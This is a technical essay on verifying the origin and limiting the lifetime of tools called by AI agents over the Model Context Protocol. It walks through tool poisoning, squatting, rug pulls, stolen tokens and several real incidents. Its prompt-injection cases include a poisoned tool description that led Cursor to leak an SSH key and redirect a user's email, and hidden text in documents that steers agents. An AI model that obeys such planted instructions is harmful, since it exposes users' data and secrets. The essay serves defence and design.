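# Verified origins and limited lifetimes for the tools of AI agents

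## What must be guaranteed about a tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions that other software carries out. The model produces only text, so to send an email or read a file, the agent must call a tool, which is a function outside the model. Outside parties write many of these tools, run them on their own machines and change them when they like. Anyone who lets an agent use such a tool therefore relies on each call reaching the tool somebody approved, under a permission that somebody issued for that purpose and that is still in force.

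The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and by May 2026 it had become the de facto standard for connecting AI applications to tools, according to the US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to send a quarterly report to her auditor. She tells an agent to email this one file to this one address. The agent can't send email by itself, so she has connected it to a mail server that a third party runs. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is any program that offers tools. The application she types into is the host; the MCP documentation gives Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates with exactly one server, which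 may run on the user's computer or remotely.

1. The client sends the mail server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tool definitions. Each has a name, here `send_email`, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts: recipient, subject, body, attachment.
2. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, next to the user's request.
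3. The model, in its role as planner, proposes a call to `send_email` with the auditor's address as recipient and the report as attachment.
4. The host checks the proposal against its rules and may ask the user to confirm.
5. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
6. The server runs its code, which hands the message to a mail provider, and returns a result such as "Message sent". The host passes the result to the model.

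The model never contacts the server directly, so step 4 is the natural place for a check. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, treats the host as the point of enforcement and adds that a human's approval there is often the only line of defence. The sample requests for step 5 in *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a page of the specification, and in the announcement of the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) identify the tool only by name. They contain no hash of the definition and no identifier for the code, so nothing in the message ties the name to what the user saw or to what will run.

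### The links from publisher to call

For the call to be the one the user approved, four links have to hold:

1. Publisher to code: the code comes unaltered from the publisher whom the user meant to trust.
2. Code to definition: the definition describes what the code does and does nothing else.
3. Definition to running server: the server that receives the call still presents the approved definition and still runs the code behind it.
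4. User's request to call: the tool and the arguments are the ones that the request requires.

Tool squatting breaks the link between a tool's publisher and its code. An attacker publishes a server whose name differs by one letter from the mail vendor's, or offers a tool called `send_email` with the vendor's description copied word for word. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on MCP, lists squatting on server names and squatting on tool names as separate attacks. The first misleads whoever installs the server, and the second misleads the software that chooses among the available tools. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a single server, so two servers can each offer a `send_email`. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if *k* squatters copy a description exactly, a selector that reads only descriptions finds the right tool with probability 1/(*k*+1),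 which is one in two with a single copy and one in nine with eight.

The link from code to definition is weak because the publisher writes both and no step in the exchange above compares them. A mail tool with an ordinary description could send the report to the auditor and a second copy to the tool's publisher. Tool poisoning puts instructions to the model in the definition itself. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the attack with a tool called `add`. Its description contained instructions to read a configuration file and the user's private SSH key (a login secret) and to pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor, a coding agent, followed these instructions when the researchers connected the tool. It asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog left out most of the argument, including the key. The function itself returned the sum of two numbers.

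A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after approval, and it breaks the link from the definition to the running server. After the user approves the mail tool, for example, the server might send a description with a hidden instruction, or send the old description while new code copies every message elsewhere. Pinning, which Invariant Labs recommended, deals with the altered description. The client records a hash of the approved definition, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and refuses any definition with a different hash. Pinning does not detect the new code, because the text and its hash stay the same. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, would also include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests and replies that its back end handles. This would reveal a change to the contract, but not a code change that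 still respects it.

Behavioural drift is a change in what a tool does while its definition stays the same. It can happen without malice, for example when the mail vendor fixes a bug or switches providers. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, and 7 of them deviated from their recorded responses even though their pinned versions had not changed. A changed response is not in itself a sign of an attack, but the result shows that an unchanged version number is rather weak evidence of unchanged behaviour.

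A tool call can fail to match the user's request even when the mail tool is otherwise sound. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a `send_email` tool and to a malicious server whose only tool again added numbers. The malicious tool's description included the claim that all emails had to go to a certain address to avoid technical problems. Cursor then used the genuine mail tool to send the user's mail to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack did not require the malicious tool to run. Both experiments tested a single client with servers the researchers had built. They show that the attacks work but do not measure how often they succeed.

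### Three lifetimes

An approval, a credential and a task each last a different length of time. A tool's approval is a judgement about its publisher, code and definition. That judgement stays sound until one of them changes, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen.

A credential is a secret that gives access to a service. The mail server in the example requires a token with each request, and the token works until it expires or its issuer cancels it. Many MCP implementations use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. When the NSA reviewed the protocol in May 2026, before the July revision, it found that MCP did not specify how to refresh or revoke such tokens or how to control their reuse.

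Finally, the task needs the mail tool only once, for a few seconds. If the user approved the tool in March, the token works for an hour and the agent sends the email two minutes into that hour, then for the other 58 minutes it can send mail that nobody asked for, with an approved tool and a valid token. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this problem with a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent needs the second file only until the tests pass, but an ordinary allowlist leaves that file open for the whole session.

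A single expiry time cannot cover all of this. A two-minute token would suit the mail example but would be too short for an agent that has to wait a day for a missing figure before it sends the report. And if the vendor replaces the tool's code ten minutes into the hour, the token keeps working even though the approval was for the old code. The NSA observed that a server users already trust can often gain new functions or new access to data without new approval.

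A grant is a single issued permission or capability, with a scope, a start and a condition that ends it. Revocation ends a grant, before or at its expiry, so that later uses fail. Stale use is the use of a grant after the condition that justified it has ended, as in the 58-minute example above.

### Permissions, capabilities and the confused deputy

A permission is a rule, held by whoever enforces it, about which actions a party may take. The mail server might keep a list on which this user's agent appears with the right to send. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and also carries the right to perform stated actions on it, so that the holder needs nothing else. (MCP's own documents mostly use the word in another sense, for a feature that a client or server supports.)

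*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident that persuaded Hardy that the distinction matters. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. It kept usage statistics in a file there, so the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

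Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to put output in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list would need updating with each new one. The engineers did add a system call with which the compiler could declare whose authority it was using, but they soon met applications that needed more than two authorities. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and its user, and could not keep them apart. The term "confused deputy" now means a program with broad rights that somebody induces to use them for that person's ends. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output. A user with no right to the billing file would have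 no reference to it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, traces the difference between access lists and capabilities to how a program refers to things. Under an access list, the program uses a name that anybody might learn, and the system looks up the program's rights separately. A capability combines the reference and the right. The paper also answers the common objection that capabilities can't be revoked. To give Bob temporary access to Carol, Alice gives him a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol. When Alice tells the forwarder to stop, the reference stops working for Bob and for anyone he has passed it to. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally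 different.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance for tool designers makes the same distinction. A server may return an identifier, or handle, for something like a draft email, and the agent passes it back in later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, then according to the guidance "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights on every use. Without authentication, the server can't check those rights and anyone with the handle can use it, so the handle should be hard to guess and short-lived.

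An agent with a mail tool is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's right to send mail, and it reads text by people who don't have that right. Suppose a contractor wrote the quarterly report and added an instruction, in white type on the last page, to send the file to a different address. If the model follows it, this is prompt injection, in which text in a document, web page or tool result works as an instruction.

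The agent may well be worse off than the compiler. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers can make a database engine keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. The user's request and the contractor's sentence arrive in the same stream. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects that a complete fix may never come. This is an unproven judgement about current models, but the practical advice, to use safeguards that contain no language model to limit what the system can do, is sensible either way. David C also passes on the suggestion that, while a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should be cut to those of that person. In the mail example, this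 rule would prevent the agent from sending mail for the user once it had read the contractor's report, unless the host had fixed the recipient beforehand.

If the agent held only a capability to send this report to the auditor once, the hidden sentence could not make it send anything else or send the report to anyone else. But an agent that also holds a capability for a mailing list can still pick the wrong one. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats the planner as untrusted. The planner may propose any call, but separate software decides which calls exist and which may run.

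### The two guarantees and their assumptions

Under the origin guarantee, if a call takes effect at time *t*, the tool implementation that executed it matches the record of an approval in force at *t*. A match can mean different things, because the host may compare a hash of the definition, a publisher's signature, an attestation (a signed statement about a tool or server that another party can check) or the tool's responses to test inputs. Each comparison leaves something out. Chen and colleagues, who use test inputs, state that agreement with recorded responses does not establish the identity of the server or of its code. The guarantee also depends on the approval being sound. If the mail tool was already leaking messages when the user approved it, an implementation that matches the record will still leak them.

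The lifetime guarantee concerns the grant. Let a grant *g* start at time *s* and end at time *e*, whether because its term runs out, its task closes or somebody revokes it. A call that relies on *g* alone may take effect at time *t* only if *s* ≤ *t* < *e* and the call is within the scope of *g*. From *e* onwards the call must fail, even if an identical call succeeded earlier. A new grant may allow the same action again. Santos-Grueiro also requires that, after a grant closes, actions that depend on it disappear from the options shown to the planner. His version takes effect at the first planner turn after the enforcing software has processed the closing event, so it does not cover the time between the event and that turn.

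Even together, the guarantees do not ensure that a tool call matches the user's request. In the redirected-mail experiment, the approved tool ran, and the agent could have held a current grant. A scope that named the recipient would have stopped the message, provided the user had supplied that address.

Both guarantees assume that every call passes through a reference monitor, a component that the planner can neither alter nor bypass. If the agent can also open a command shell and contact the mail provider directly, it can avoid the checks on `send_email`. Santos-Grueiro also requires a sound catalogue of what each call touches. If the catalogue omitted the mail tool's blind-copy field, the monitor would treat a message to the auditor and ten strangers as a message to the auditor alone.

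Keys and tokens must also be protected from theft. A thief with the publisher's signing key can produce a hostile server with a valid signature, and a thief with the user's bearer token can send mail without involving the agent.

The last shared assumption is that clocks and event signals are trustworthy. An expiry time is only as reliable as the clock of whoever enforces it. A grant that ends "when the email has gone" depends on a signal that the email has gone, which in the example comes from the third-party server. If the server delivers the message but returns an error, the grant stays open and the agent may send the report again. With parallel calls, a call that the monitor cleared just before the grant ended can still take effect afterwards, so the monitor has to recheck the grant immediately before the effect, as Santos-Grueiro notes.

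Different claims about tool calls need different kinds of evidence. A specification defines what a conforming program must do, but not what programs in use actually do. Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and surveys of deployed tools give some idea of how common its preconditions are. Proofs show what follows from stated assumptions. Controlled experiments measure whether a mechanism changes the outcome on chosen tasks, and repeated tests of live tools detect changes on the inputs tested. Studies of users and administrators are needed to find out whether people notice what they approve and withdraw what is no longer needed.

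## What the Model Context Protocol specification guarantees

The MCP specification labels its rules MUST, SHOULD or MAY. A program that breaks a MUST rule does not conform. A SHOULD rule is a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and a MAY rule is optional. Users can therefore count on every conforming program to follow only the MUST rules.

Under the page on tools in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a human SHOULD be able to deny any tool call, and the application SHOULD show the arguments before it sends them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. These are only recommendations, so a host that runs every call without asking can still conform. Since the protocol doesn't require a first approval, it could hardly require a second one after a tool changes. The specification does require servers to validate inputs and implement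 "proper access controls", among other things, but a client can't tell from the messages it receives whether they do.

### Authorization from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July 2026 revision as the fifth release of the specification. The first came out in November 2024, and others followed in March, June and November 2025.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added authorization based on OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues an access token to a client once the user consents. Since June 2025, every server has had to check on every request that the token was meant for it, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. Suppose a user's mail server and calendar server accept tokens from the same authorization server. Without the check, a malicious calendar server could use the token the client sends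 it to read the user's mail. The November 2025 revision added incremental consent, which lets a client request more rights when it needs them.

In July 2026 the maintainers addressed how clients verify the identity of an authorization server. An MCP client often deals with many such servers, which exposes it to mix-up attacks. In these attacks, a hostile authorization server tricks the client into handing over a one-time code that an honest one issued, and the attacker then tries to exchange the code for a token. To prevent this, the client records which issuer it expects and checks it against the `iss` parameter, which names the issuer, before redeeming the code. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the revision, clients MUST check `iss` when it is present, but authorization servers only SHOULD send it, so a response without it can still pass. The maintainers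 expect to close this gap in a later version, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. Clients must also store their registration credentials under the issuer's name and must not use them with any other issuer.

These rules establish who issued a token and which server may accept it, but not who wrote the server's code or whether that code has changed.

The authorization rules also apply only to servers that a client reaches over HTTP. A client can instead start a server as a program on the user's own computer and communicate with it through standard input and output (stdio). Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can run arbitrary code because the user started it, and that the official software development kits (SDKs) do not defend the client against it. Any assurance about a local server's origin therefore has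 to come before the program starts.

### Change notices and annotations

A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol already had this rule, also as a SHOULD. Since July 2026, the notice goes only to clients that have opened a stream to receive it. The notice does not name the tool or describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the previous one. The recommendation does not cover changes to a tool's code that leave its definition unchanged, because the list stays the same.

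Under the July revision, a server must not show different tools on different connections or change its tool list as a side effect of other requests. It may change the list over time and vary it with the caller's authorization. A security team that inspects a server through its own account may therefore not see the definitions that other employees receive.

Tool annotations, added in March 2025, are optional fields in a tool's definition that describe its behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite things. Two more fields cover whether a repeated call is safe and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. If a server omits all four, the defaults describe a tool that may make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with outside parties. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless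 they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations recounts how the maintainers arrived at this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting clients weigh it. In practice, most clients trust a server because the user installed it. This makes a rug pull possible. If a client skips confirmation for read-only tools from installed servers, a server can remove the confirmation dialog by changing one annotation value after installation.

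The post states that a hint cannot enforce anything, and it recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee. As of March 2026, five Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), the documents through which the protocol changes, proposed further annotations, including a `trustedHint`. The maintainers' test is whether a field's usefulness depends on its being true. If it does, the field belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

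### Requests without sessions

Until July 2026, a client using a remote server began with a handshake. The server could answer with a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. This tied the client to one server machine unless the operator gave all the machines a shared session store. The July revision removes the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's supported features, so any copy of the server can answer it.

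The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post calls such requests self-describing. They describe the client and the message format but identify the tool only by name. That name now also appears in an HTTP header, and servers reject a request if the header and body don't match. A company's gateway can therefore block `send_email` without reading the body, but it can't tell from the request which version of the tool the user approved. Servers should identify themselves in each result, but they choose their own names, and the specification advises clients not to use those names to tell servers apart.

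Sessions also gave servers a natural way to tell which client owned what. When the maintainers removed sessions, they also dropped the command that listed a client's running tasks, because they saw no safe way to limit the list to the right client. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) concludes that operators now have to inspect every call, whereas before they might have focused on the start of a session.

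The revision adds a way to get a decision from the user during a call. A server can reply that it needs more input, for instance an answer to "Delete 3 files?", and the client sends the call again with the user's answer. The server may ask only while it is processing a request from the client. Asking the user can prevent an accident when the server is honest, but it offers little protection against a dishonest server, because the server writes the question.

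### A definition that changes while its copy is fresh

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires every complete tool list to carry two new fields. The first, `ttlMs`, is how many milliseconds the client may consider the list fresh. A list received at time *t*₀ is fresh at time *t* if *t* < *t*₀ + `ttlMs`. The second, `cacheScope`, determines whether a shared cache may serve the list to everyone (`public`) or only under the same authorization (`private`).

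In the quarterly report example, suppose the mail server sets `ttlMs` to 300,000 (five minutes) and the client holds a token valid until 11:00.

| Time | Event | Client's copy of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The client fetches the tool list. The user reads the description of `send_email` and approves the tool. | Fresh and correct |
| 10:02 | The vendor installs new code that also stores every message in an archive, and adds a sentence about this to the description. | Fresh but out of date |
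| 10:03 | The agent sends the report. The host works from the old description, and the server runs the new code. | Fresh but out of date |
| 10:05 | The five minutes end. The client does nothing, because it doesn't need the list. | Stale |
| 10:20 | The host needs the list and fetches it again. | Fresh and correct |
| 10:21 | The agent sends another message, under the approval from 10:00. | Fresh and correct |

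The report entered the archive at 10:03 without the user's knowledge, and nobody had broken a caching rule. The caching page allows servers to change a list before its `ttlMs` runs out and calls the value "a freshness hint, not a guarantee". If the client had subscribed to change notices and the vendor had sent one at 10:02, the client would have treated its copy as stale and could have fetched the new description before the call. A `ttlMs` of zero would have had a similar effect.

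But the call at 10:21 shows that a current copy isn't enough. The host had the new description by then, but no rule required it to compare the two versions or ask the user again. If the host files approvals under the tool's name, the old approval carries over. The token works throughout because its expiry doesn't depend on `ttlMs`. If the vendor had changed nothing, the client's copy would still have gone stale at 10:05, but the user's approval would have been as sound as before. A grant that runs from *s* to *e* therefore needs its own end time, separate from *t*₀ + `ttlMs`.

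*SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026) introduced the two fields because many clients and servers struggle to keep open the long-lived streams that change notices need, and because a client that does receive notices still can't tell how stable a list is. The proposal rates the risk of a malicious server setting an excessively long time as minimal, since a client can ignore the hint or fetch the list early if it suspects a change. The caching rules therefore set no maximum. This is reasonable for a cache, but a client needs some reason to suspect a change, and the proposal's examples are errors about missing methods or invalid parameters. The archiving mail tool accepts the same arguments as before, so it produces no error.

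The `public` setting lets an intermediary between the publisher and the host, such as a company gateway, fetch a list once and serve it to every employee, even if the original request carried one employee's token. The list has no signature, so an employee's host can't detect whether the gateway altered it. A smaller problem is that long lists arrive in pages, each with its own `ttlMs`, so a client that mixes cached and new pages may combine two versions of the list. A client that wants to pin the whole list should fetch every page again, starting from the first. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* says that the official Python SDK defaults to cautious values, zero and `private`, and that clients may ignore the hints.

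### State handles and stolen strings

Without sessions, a server needs another way to connect one call with the next. The recommended way is an explicit handle. A tool such as `create_draft` returns the handle into the model's context, and the model includes it in a later call to `send_draft`.

The maintainers give two reasons for preferring handles to hidden session state. First, any copy of the server that can look up the handle can process the call. Second, the handle is visible to the model, which can combine several handles, pass them between tools and reason about them. It could not do this with an identifier hidden in a header. The maintainers report that handles worked better in practice, but their release posts include no measurements.

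Critics object to this visibility. Backslash Security argues that a stolen conversation used to be useless for taking over a session because it didn't contain the session identifier, but now anyone who obtains the handle can gain access. Kale describes a prompt injection attack in which an instruction planted in a support ticket or a tool result could make the model reveal a handle, which the attacker could then present to the server. In the mail example, hidden text in the contractor's report might tell the agent to include the draft's identifier in a web request. The attacker could then read the draft if the server accepts the identifier as proof of permission to open it.

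The remedy is to require more than the handle. When the server creates a draft, it records the authenticated user who asked for it. On every later request, it verifies the access token and refuses the call unless the token's user owns the handle, so a thief cannot use a stolen handle with his own token. The check also stops an attacker who plants a handle to his own draft, hoping that the user's agent will attach the report to it. MCP's guidance for tool designers recommends this check, and Kale likewise asks for validation on every request. However, the guidance is not binding. The binding text only requires proper access controls in general terms, so the critics are right that much depends on each server's developer.

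Even a strict ownership check can't stop the agent from misusing the user's own handles. If the hidden text makes the agent send a different one of the user's drafts, the call succeeds because both the token and the handle belong to her. This is the confused deputy problem again, and preventing it would require a narrower grant. A server without authentication has no owner to check, and making its handles hard to guess doesn't stop an attacker who can read the conversation.

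The expiry of a handle also doesn't end the permission behind it. The guidance recommends that a call with an expired handle return an explanatory error, so that the model can create a new handle. An agent whose draft expires after a day can open another immediately, as long as its token still works.

### Signing, pinning and renewed approval up to November 2026

No MCP document published by late November 2026, including the July changelog, requires signed tool definitions, pinning, or renewed approval after a change. A host may add these protections itself.

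According to Kale's summary, the NSA warned in its May 2026 guidance that adoption of MCP had outpaced the protocol's security model. The July revision fills only part of the gap the agency found in token handling. It explains how to request refresh tokens from one common type of authorization server, but its changelog contains nothing on revocation. The revision also binds a client's registration credentials to an issuer, but this binding doesn't cover bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen one. Trusted servers can also still gain new functions without new approval, which was the agency's other concern.

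The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest, a type of hash, for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from an independent project that monitors MCP traffic, described the proposal as open and unmerged on 1 May, and the July changelog does not include it. The digest would help only if the client pinned it, because a server that changes a tool can also publish a new digest.

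SEP-1763 would standardize interceptors, components that inspect messages between client and server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, a validator passes or rejects a message and a mutator alters it. A validator could compare each definition with a pinned copy, and if every call had to pass through it, it could serve as a reference monitor. The proposal would standardize where such checks run but let operators choose them. The charter still listed the proposal as a draft in July, but MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026) records that the original issue closed on 22 April and that a revised text replaced it. Interceptors are not among the changes in the July revision.

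*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) announced five priority areas on 22 August. The security area concerns the identity of the agents that call tools. The work includes Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a stolen token is useless without the key (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also includes ways for an agent to pass narrower authority to sub-agents. The announcement does not mention signed definitions, pinning or renewed approval. Proposals outside the five areas are still possible, but the maintainers will review them after the others.

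As of late November, the charter of the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group covered attestation of servers, the integrity of local packages, and changes to tools after approval. It left open whether to treat those changes as "versioning, re-approval, or security events". The group can assess a proposal and pass it on, but another group has to turn it into a rule.

On 10 November, the maintainers presented a draft extension for file transfers on the Model Context Protocol blog. It lets a tool require a SHA-256 digest of a file that the user sends, but the core protocol does not let the user require a digest of the tool. The maintainers plan to publish the next specification on 30 March 2027. On their regular schedule, proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, so a rule on pinning or renewed approval would have to be ready by about mid-January to be included.

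## Reported failures and surveys of deployed tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves pinning and renewed approval to each host, so users have these protections only if the makers of their software built them. In 2025, security researchers and affected companies described several cases in which an approved tool, or a credential issued to one, was used to do something the user had never agreed to. Surveys of deployed tools provide rates that these individual cases cannot, but only for the tools sampled, and they rarely reveal intent or harm.

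### Definitions that carried the attack from the start

Invariant Labs published its two experiments with Cursor on 1 April 2025. In the first, the poisoned `add` tool contained hidden instructions from the beginning, so pinning its hash would have kept the malicious version in place. Cursor gave the user an incomplete view of the tool, and one of the hidden instructions was to distract the user with an explanation of how addition works. The user could have refused if Cursor had displayed the whole definition and every argument. Invariant Labs therefore recommended that hosts show which parts of a description reach the model.

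In the experiment with redirected mail, the agent never mentioned the new recipient to the user, and the address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call. The mail server was genuine and its definition had not changed, so checking that server's origin would not have helped. A rule limiting recipients to those the user had named would have stopped the message. Invariant Labs proposed stricter boundaries between servers and named its own software as one way to build them.

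Willison, a software developer, describes a toxic mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and notes that MCP tools can easily create it. Both experiments contained all three.

Invariant Labs also described the rug pull, but did not run one. It reasoned that a server could change a tool's definition after approval and use the new definition to redirect calls to somebody else's tool. The user's log would show only the trusted tool, because the agent would not need to call the malicious one. This was still a prediction in April 2025, but Invariant Labs pointed to a similar risk in package indexes such as PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where a publisher can add harmful code to a package after users have come to trust it.

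### An approval that survived a change of command

Three months later, researchers at the security company Check Point found a closely related flaw in Cursor. It concerned the command that starts a server rather than the definition the server sends.

A project in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command to run on the user's computer and, optionally, arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *CVE-2025-54136* that once an entry was approved, Cursor recognised it by its name alone. Anyone who could edit the file could keep the name and replace the command, and Cursor would run the replacement without asking again.

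The researchers tested this by getting approval for a harmless command and then replacing it with one that gave them remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command every time the user opened the project. Teams usually share such files through a common repository, so the attacker needed write access to that repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the flaw's entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also covers an attacker who edits the file on the victim's own computer. It lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and below as vulnerable.

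The user had approved one particular command, and that approval should have ended when the command changed, but Cursor continued to accept it, a case of stale use. Comparing the whole entry with the approved copy would have revealed the change, and Cursor adopted such a check. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any edit to an entry, even one added space, triggered a new approval request.

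This repair covers the text of the entry but not the program that the command starts. Check Point's replacement command launched a script file. If the approved entry had pointed to a harmless script from the start, an attacker could have rewritten the script without changing the entry, and comparing entries would not have revealed the attack. The same problem arises when an entry starts the newest version of a package. To detect such changes, the host would also have to check the code.

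Tenable, another security company, lists the flaw's severity as 7.2 on the standard ten-point scale and says nobody exploited it before disclosure. The evidence is a reproducible demonstration in a widely used product, with no known victims.

### A mail server that copied every message

People had installed `postmark-mcp`, the tool in this case. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, kept the code of its own MCP server on GitHub but, according to the company, had not published it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The name was therefore free, and a developer with no connection to Postmark took the code, published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`, and released a series of versions that worked as expected.

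Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an address belonging to the developer, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the change. The Hacker News (2025) dates the release to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, was published on 26 September and confirms that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

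From the first day, users who thought they were installing Postmark's server got a stranger's copy. This is tool squatting, and a check on who had published the package would have caught it. Postmark advised using only packages listed in its own documentation. A developer who checked the publisher's reputation instead might well have been reassured, because Koi found a software engineer who used his real name and had a page full of legitimate projects, and The Hacker News counted 31 other packages under the same npm account.

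The added line was also a rug pull. Koi says that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a host that had pinned the tool's definition would have found the same hash as before. Confirming each call would not have helped either, because the server added the second recipient after the call left the host. In the quarterly report example, the user would have seen only the auditor's address and approved the message. The agent then received the usual report of success, so tests that compare a tool's responses with earlier ones would also have passed.

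Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected existing users for as long as they kept that version, but not someone who first installed the package after 17 September. That person needed somebody to examine the code. Koi says its commercial scanning product flagged the new version for a suspicious change in behaviour. The mail provider could also have refused the blind copy, regardless of the server's code, if it had accepted only the auditor's address as a recipient under this grant. The provider's logs recorded the blind copies, and both Koi and The Hacker News told users to search them.

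The extent of the harm is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that a fifth were in active use, and counts each of those as one organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives an estimate of 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi says it is guessing. A download may be a test or an automated copy, and several downloads may come from one organisation.

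The published dates also conflict with Koi's description of a tool that had been trusted for months. According to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version, and it had 1,643 downloads in total. That total is consistent with 1,500 downloads a week only if nearly all of them came in a single week. If the dates are right, the developer released all the clean versions (fifteen, according to both Koi and Postmark) in two days, and few users can have relied on the tool for long before it changed. Neither account gives a confirmed number of victims.

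When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already running kept sending mail to him until their users removed them. Users also had to replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email in the meantime.

Attackers can also publish malicious code under a package name that belongs to the expected publisher. In November 2025, OSV listed versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of `@postman/postman-mcp-server` as malicious. (Postman makes software for testing interfaces between programs and is unrelated to Postmark.) The entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud 2.0, a wave of attacks that compromised prominent npm packages. Only the owner of the `@postman` account on npm can publish under names that begin that way, so anyone who checked the publisher would have found the right one. Only pinning an earlier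 version or inspecting the code could have helped. The listing shows that the registry offered these versions, but not how many people ran them.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Thieves stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the sales-software company Salesloft, without having to alter a tool. Drift stored the tokens to connect to its customers' other services, above all Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. The customers had approved continuing access by Drift, but the thieves now held the tokens that allowed it.

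The intrusion began months before the data theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, quoting the company, reports that an intruder gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder had got into GitHub when it released these details in September.

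Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens.

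The revocation of 20 August evidently did not cover tokens from Drift's email integration. The thief had also used these tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and then revoked them. Salesloft had at first indicated that the theft did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection, but Google now told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

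The customers still wanted Drift connected, and the thief presented valid, unexpired tokens for data they covered, so this was not stale use in the strict sense. A system that strictly enforced every grant's start, end and scope would have allowed the exports. The assumption that tokens are safe from theft proved false, and the long life of the credentials then determined how much time the thief had.

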